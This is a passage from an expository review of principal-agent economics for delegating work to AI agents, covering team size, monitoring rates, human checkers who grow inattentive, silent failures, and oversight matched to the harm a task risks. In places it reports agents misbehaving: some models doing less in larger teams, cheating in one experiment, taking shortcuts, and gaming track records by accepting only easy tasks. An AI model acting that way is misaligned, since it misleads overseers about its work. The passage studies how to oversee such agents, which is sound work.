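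An outside principal can solve the problem by keeping some of the project's value when the result is poor. If the principal pays each operator 5 when the project is worth 10, and pays each of them 0.70 less for every missing check, both operators make their checks. But the principal then keeps 0.40 when one check is missing and nothing when both are done, so it has a reason to claim that a check is missing.

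Two agents run by the same company don't have this problem, because the company collects both shares and pays for both checks. But some models do less for the team in larger groups even when no money is at stake, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Malenfant's game.

### How many agents to put on a job

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how large a team should be and how strongly the principal should reward it. The model has n identical agents. Each puts in effort e at a cost of ½ce², and the principal sees only the team's total, with an error of variance G(n)σ². G grows faster than n, so larger teams are harder to measure. Each agent receives a fixed sum plus b for every unit of measured output. If a unit is worth q to the principal and r is the agents' aversion to risk, the best rate for a team of a given size is

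b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

A principal that can't change the size of its team should therefore lower the rate when measurement gets noisier. One that can change it does better by using fewer agents. For example, with q = 1 and G(n) = n², the best team has 1/√(rcσ²) agents:

| | rcσ² | Agents | Rate b | Profit, as a multiple of 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 0.01 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
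| Four times the noise, same team | 0.04 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Four times the noise, best team | 0.04 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The best team shrinks by half, but the best rate stays at 0.50. Ray proves that the rate stays exactly constant only if G is proportional to a power of n, such as n². With other forms of G, the rate can fall as noise rises, but by less than it would in a team of fixed size. The result also requires identical agents. For agents as different as A and B, Ray doubts the rate would stay exactly constant and only conjectures that the best team would still shrink. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no data from working AI agents.

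The scheme also requires each operator to pay to join the team. With ten agents, each at a rate of 0.50, the principal pays out 5 for each unit of output, although a unit is worth only 1. It recovers the money through the fixed sum, which is negative. The scheme would be unworkable if operators refused to pay in advance.

Ray also considers adding a supervisor, which could be another AI agent, that uses resources to reduce the measurement error. When G is a power of n, the supervisor is worth hiring only if it makes a larger team worthwhile. Ray finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

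Ray treats risk aversion as a preference for safety and finds that a stronger preference leads to smaller teams and less total monitoring. Ray's formulas imply that monitoring per agent stays the same, so the total falls only because there are fewer agents. Risk aversion is a poor substitute for concern about safety because it penalizes unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones, and because silent failures count as successes in the measured total.

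### When a team does better than one agent

Theory doesn't settle whether adding a second agent helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system combined their outputs. In the others, they exchanged messages as equals, worked under an orchestrator, or did both. The 260 combinations covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

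| Task and kind of team | Performance relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, under an orchestrator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, as equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game, all four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These are proportional changes. If a single agent succeeded at 40% of tasks, a gain of 80.8% would raise that to 72%, and a loss of 70% would lower it to 12%.

Financial analysis splits into parts that several agents can do at once. In the planning game, each step limits the next, so an agent needs to know everything that has happened so far. Teammates share this history in messages that omit some of it, and each has only part of the computing budget. Teams also did worse on work that required many tools.

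On tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower performance. Every success rate in the running example is at least 50%, so this pattern favours giving each task to one agent. The threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it. The model was better at identifying the best arrangement, which it did in 87% of the held-out cases. The experiment divided a fixed amount of computation among the agents, and a principal willing to pay for more might get better results from a team.

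Teams also differed in how far mistakes spread. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before they reached the final output. A principal that does split a task should therefore have someone check the parts before combining them.

A team can also consist of copies of one model with different instructions. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, use a principal-agent model to find when this produces something that a single copy could not. Their example is a list of references on several topics. Combining lists can help in three ways:

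- It can cover more topics than any one copy's list.
- It can produce a list that no copy is able to write, for instance by removing entries that only one copy included.
- It can turn lists that each reach some limit of the model's abilities into one that stays within those limits, but that no instruction would have produced directly.

They prove that a method of combining outputs that does none of these adds nothing, however the principal writes the instructions. In their model, each copy always produces its best output for the instructions it receives, so the result doesn't cover the simpler benefit of trying a task several times and keeping an attempt that worked.

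### Reliable agents and inattentive checkers

People who check a more reliable agent have fewer errors to find. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal that can let either a person or an AI system make a decision. The AI system's choices may suit the principal better, but the principal also wants the person to put effort into learning which choice is best. When that effort matters enough, the principal may give the person more authority, invest less in making the AI system reliable, or even adopt a biased system.

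An example with invented numbers shows how lower reliability can help. A reviewer who examines an AI system's work catches and corrects 80% of its errors. Each review takes effort worth 0.05, and each corrected error earns 0.50.

| AI system's reliability | Reviewer's expected reward for a review | Does the reviewer check? | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08 | Yes | 96% |
| 90% | 0.04 | No | 90% |

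The less reliable system produces the better result. But the principal could keep the more reliable system and pay the reviewer 0.65 for each corrected error. The expected reward for a review would then be 0.052, so the reviewer would check, and 98% of tasks would succeed. Choosing the less reliable system therefore makes sense only if the principal can't reward checking well enough.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested the effect on attention. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of them recommendations from an AI system whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better system judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on the résumés and accepted the recommendations less automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, so hiring more experienced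 checkers may not prevent it.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a careful calculation of costs can have the same result. In their model, a worker either does a task or delegates it to an AI system, and decides how much effort s to put into checking the system's output. The worker succeeds with probability p_w and the AI system with probability p_a, and checking detects a share φ(s) of its errors. The worker redoes the task after detecting an error, so a delegated task succeeds with probability

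p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. A worker who can't detect the system's errors loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 by delegating, so they delegate whenever the effort of doing the task would outweigh that loss. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate, and the worker's saved effort is worth much less to the employer.

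Because workers either do all the work or delegate all of it, a small improvement in an AI system can suddenly make results worse. Take a worker who can't detect errors and who loses 1.6 by doing the task. If the AI system succeeds 60% of the time, the worker would lose 2.1 by delegating, so they do the task themselves and succeed 75% of the time. If the system improves to 65%, the worker delegates, and the success rate falls to 65%. It won't exceed the original 75% until the system succeeds more than 75% of the time.

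Becoming better at checking can have a similar effect. A worker whose cost of doing the task is 1.25 does it personally until checking becomes easy enough, and then delegates it. By the paper's formulas, this worker detects only 22% of the system's errors when they switch, and the success rate falls from 75% to 71%. The worker would need to detect 38% of the errors for delegation to match their own success rate.

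In an extension, Huang and colleagues let tasks vary in difficulty. The worker's success rate falls from 100% on the easiest task to 50% on the hardest, and the AI system's falls from 100% to 30%. Harder tasks also cost more to do and to check. With this variation, average results change less abruptly, but AI still helps the employers of some workers and harms the employers of others.

For one worker of moderate ability (α = 0.25 and β = 0.6 in the paper's notation), the formulas imply that the worker delegates every task but checks the output only for tasks between about 0.15 and 0.86 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The easiest tasks contain few errors to find. On the hardest tasks, checking takes a lot of effort and redoing the work succeeds only about half the time, so the worker accepts the output unchecked, even though the AI system fails most often on these tasks. The exact range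 depends on functions that the researchers chose for illustration, but they also cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even where it was less accurate.

Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a success only if the clinician matched experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone (17 cases) and 39.5% with AI (15 cases), and took about a third less time with AI. The AI system alone succeeded in 36.8% (14 cases). Under the model, these rates imply that the clinician detected 9.3% of the system's errors, but that estimate depends on the one-case difference between the clinician with AI and the AI alone. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model and don't claim it tests their theory.

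The model also suggests that more workers will check what they delegate if the employer can see how carefully they check and rewards them for it. But if the employer can see only how long they spend checking, the multitask problem returns, since a reviewer can spend an hour on a document without looking for its most serious errors.

### Weighing successes against silent failures

So far the running example has ranked allocations by the number of successes. The number of silent failures matters too. Suppose 60% of A's failures on hard tasks go unnoticed, compared with 20% of B's, because a more capable agent makes errors that are harder to spot. All failures on routine tasks are noticed. (These shares are invented.)

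| Who does the hard tasks | Successes | Noticed failures | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 14.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| A, with less attentive checkers | 17.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Giving the hard tasks to A produces 2.7 more successes and 0.2 more silent failures. B is the better choice only if a silent failure does as much harm as losing 13.5 successes. If checkers come to trust A and miss 80% of its failures, the difference in silent failures grows to 0.6 and the threshold falls to 4.5 successes. A misworded comment in a program is unlikely to do enough harm to reach either threshold, but an error that exposes customers' medical records might reach both.

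More generally, if a is the share of A's hard-task failures that go unnoticed and b is the share of B's, the threshold is

2.7 / (2a − 5b).

The formula applies only when a is more than 2.5 times b, because B fails 2.5 times as often. Below that ratio, A is better on both counts. For instance, if B took shortcuts as often as in the earlier example, 28% of its failures would go unnoticed, and it would leave 1.4 silent failures to A's 1.2.

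Moving the work to B also gives up 2.7 successes per batch to avoid only 0.2 silent failures. In a typical batch, the principal accepts 9.2 of A's hard tasks, of which 8 are real successes. If an expert review finds every fault, reviewing a random sixth of the accepted tasks, or about 1.5 per batch, reduces A's silent failures to B's level. Reviewing is better than moving the work unless a review costs more than about 1.8 times the value of a task. With less attentive checkers, the principal would need to review 3.6 tasks per batch, and the most a review could cost before moving the work became better falls to 0.75 of a task's value.

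The calculation depends on how detection varies with capability, and there is little direct evidence on that. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of an AI system but reported recruiters' overall accuracy, not the share of the system's errors they caught. Huang and colleagues estimate one clinician's detection rate for a single AI system. When another model does the checking, the shared mistakes that Kim, Garg and colleagues found among accurate models give some reason to expect detection to fall as capability rises. But in Ghosh's experiment cheating did not rise steadily with model size, so silent failures may not either.

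A principal can measure the difference for its own agents by having experts grade a sample of hard tasks from A and B and counting how many of the failures its ordinary checkers had caught. Ten failures from each agent are enough to distinguish miss rates of 60% and 20% by two standard errors. At the stated success rates, that requires about 50 hard tasks from A and 20 from B. The ordinary checkers shouldn't know which tasks are in the sample, or they may look more closely than usual.

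### Matching oversight to the task

Checking every task equally makes little sense if silent failures do very different amounts of harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose matching oversight of a task to how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily the principal can verify the result.

| Task | Proposed oversight |
|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Standing permission for trusted agents, and automatic reassignment after a failure |
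| Serious harm possible | Monitoring during the work, and access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Confirmation before the agent acts, and an immediate stop or referral to a person if a critical task goes wrong |
| Hard to verify | Division into smaller parts until the principal can verify each one |

For example, an agent that drafts an email could work without interruption, while one that deletes a database would need approval for that action. An agent that passes on part of its job should pass on only the access that part requires. In a long chain of delegation, the person who set the original task can't inspect every agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask for new authority.

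Too many requests for approval can defeat their purpose, because a person who receives them constantly may begin to approve without reading. The system should therefore rarely interrupt people on low-risk work, and should require a reason or a manual step when uncertainty is high.

The proposal includes no experiments, but studies of AI agents and their checkers are relevant to several parts of it. The results on orchestrators support checking each part of a job before combining the parts. But in the same experiment, every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning, which suggests a risk in dividing tasks to make them verifiable. Smaller parts may be easier to check, but the agents doing them may lose track of how they fit together. Having one agent do all the parts and submit each for checking might avoid this, but Kim, Gu and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

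Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to bid for tasks and present certificates of their abilities. Neither measure reliably fixed the misrouting in Ma and colleagues' contract review.

Reduced monitoring for trusted agents is the part most at odds with the evidence. It saves money, and agents with good records fail less often. But Dell'Acqua's experiment suggests that people already pay less attention when an AI system is good. If the rules also require less checking, the principal may not notice when an update makes a trusted agent worse. An agent can also earn a good record by accepting only simple tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Basing the amount of checking mainly on the harm a failure could do would avoid this weakness. On critical tasks, A should then face the same minimum of random reviews as B, however good A's record is.

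### Giving critical work to one agent

If failures on critical tasks are the main danger, the principal has a strong reason to give all those tasks to A. But the principal then depends on one operator, and one agent has access to all the critical systems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the failure of a central orchestrator stops everything, and that heavy reliance on a few underlying models could make many agents fail together.

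Spreading the work reduces some of these dangers and increases others. Suppose A and B are each out of service in one batch out of 100, independently of each other. The hard tasks all stop in 1% of batches if A does them all, but in only 0.01% if A and B each do half. However, the even split yields 1.35 fewer successes per batch, so it is worthwhile only if a complete stoppage does at least as much additional harm as losing about 136 successes.

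Now suppose the 1% is the chance that an attacker takes over an agent, and that any agent with access can do the full damage. Using both agents nearly doubles the risk, from 1% to 1.99%. The principal does better to limit what each agent can reach, for example by giving A access to one database only for the duration of one task. If A and B run on the same underlying model, a single attack might work on both, and using both would also protect less against a stoppage than calculated.

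Keeping B ready as a substitute loses far fewer successes than giving it half the critical work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in advance and having agents save their progress, so that another can continue after a failure. Limiting the random swaps described earlier to tasks that are safe to try would keep B's record on hard tasks current, with a loss of 0.27 successes per batch.

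Having a usable substitute for A also protects the principal's bargaining position. If B's operator withdrew B because it never won any hard work, A's operator could keep the whole value of A's successes, as a lone bidder could in the reverse auction.

People can also be the substitute, but they lose skills they don't use. If agents do all the routine work, a person who steps in only for rare failures may no longer know the work well enough to handle them, and junior staff may never learn it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, and giving junior staff tasks just beyond their ability.
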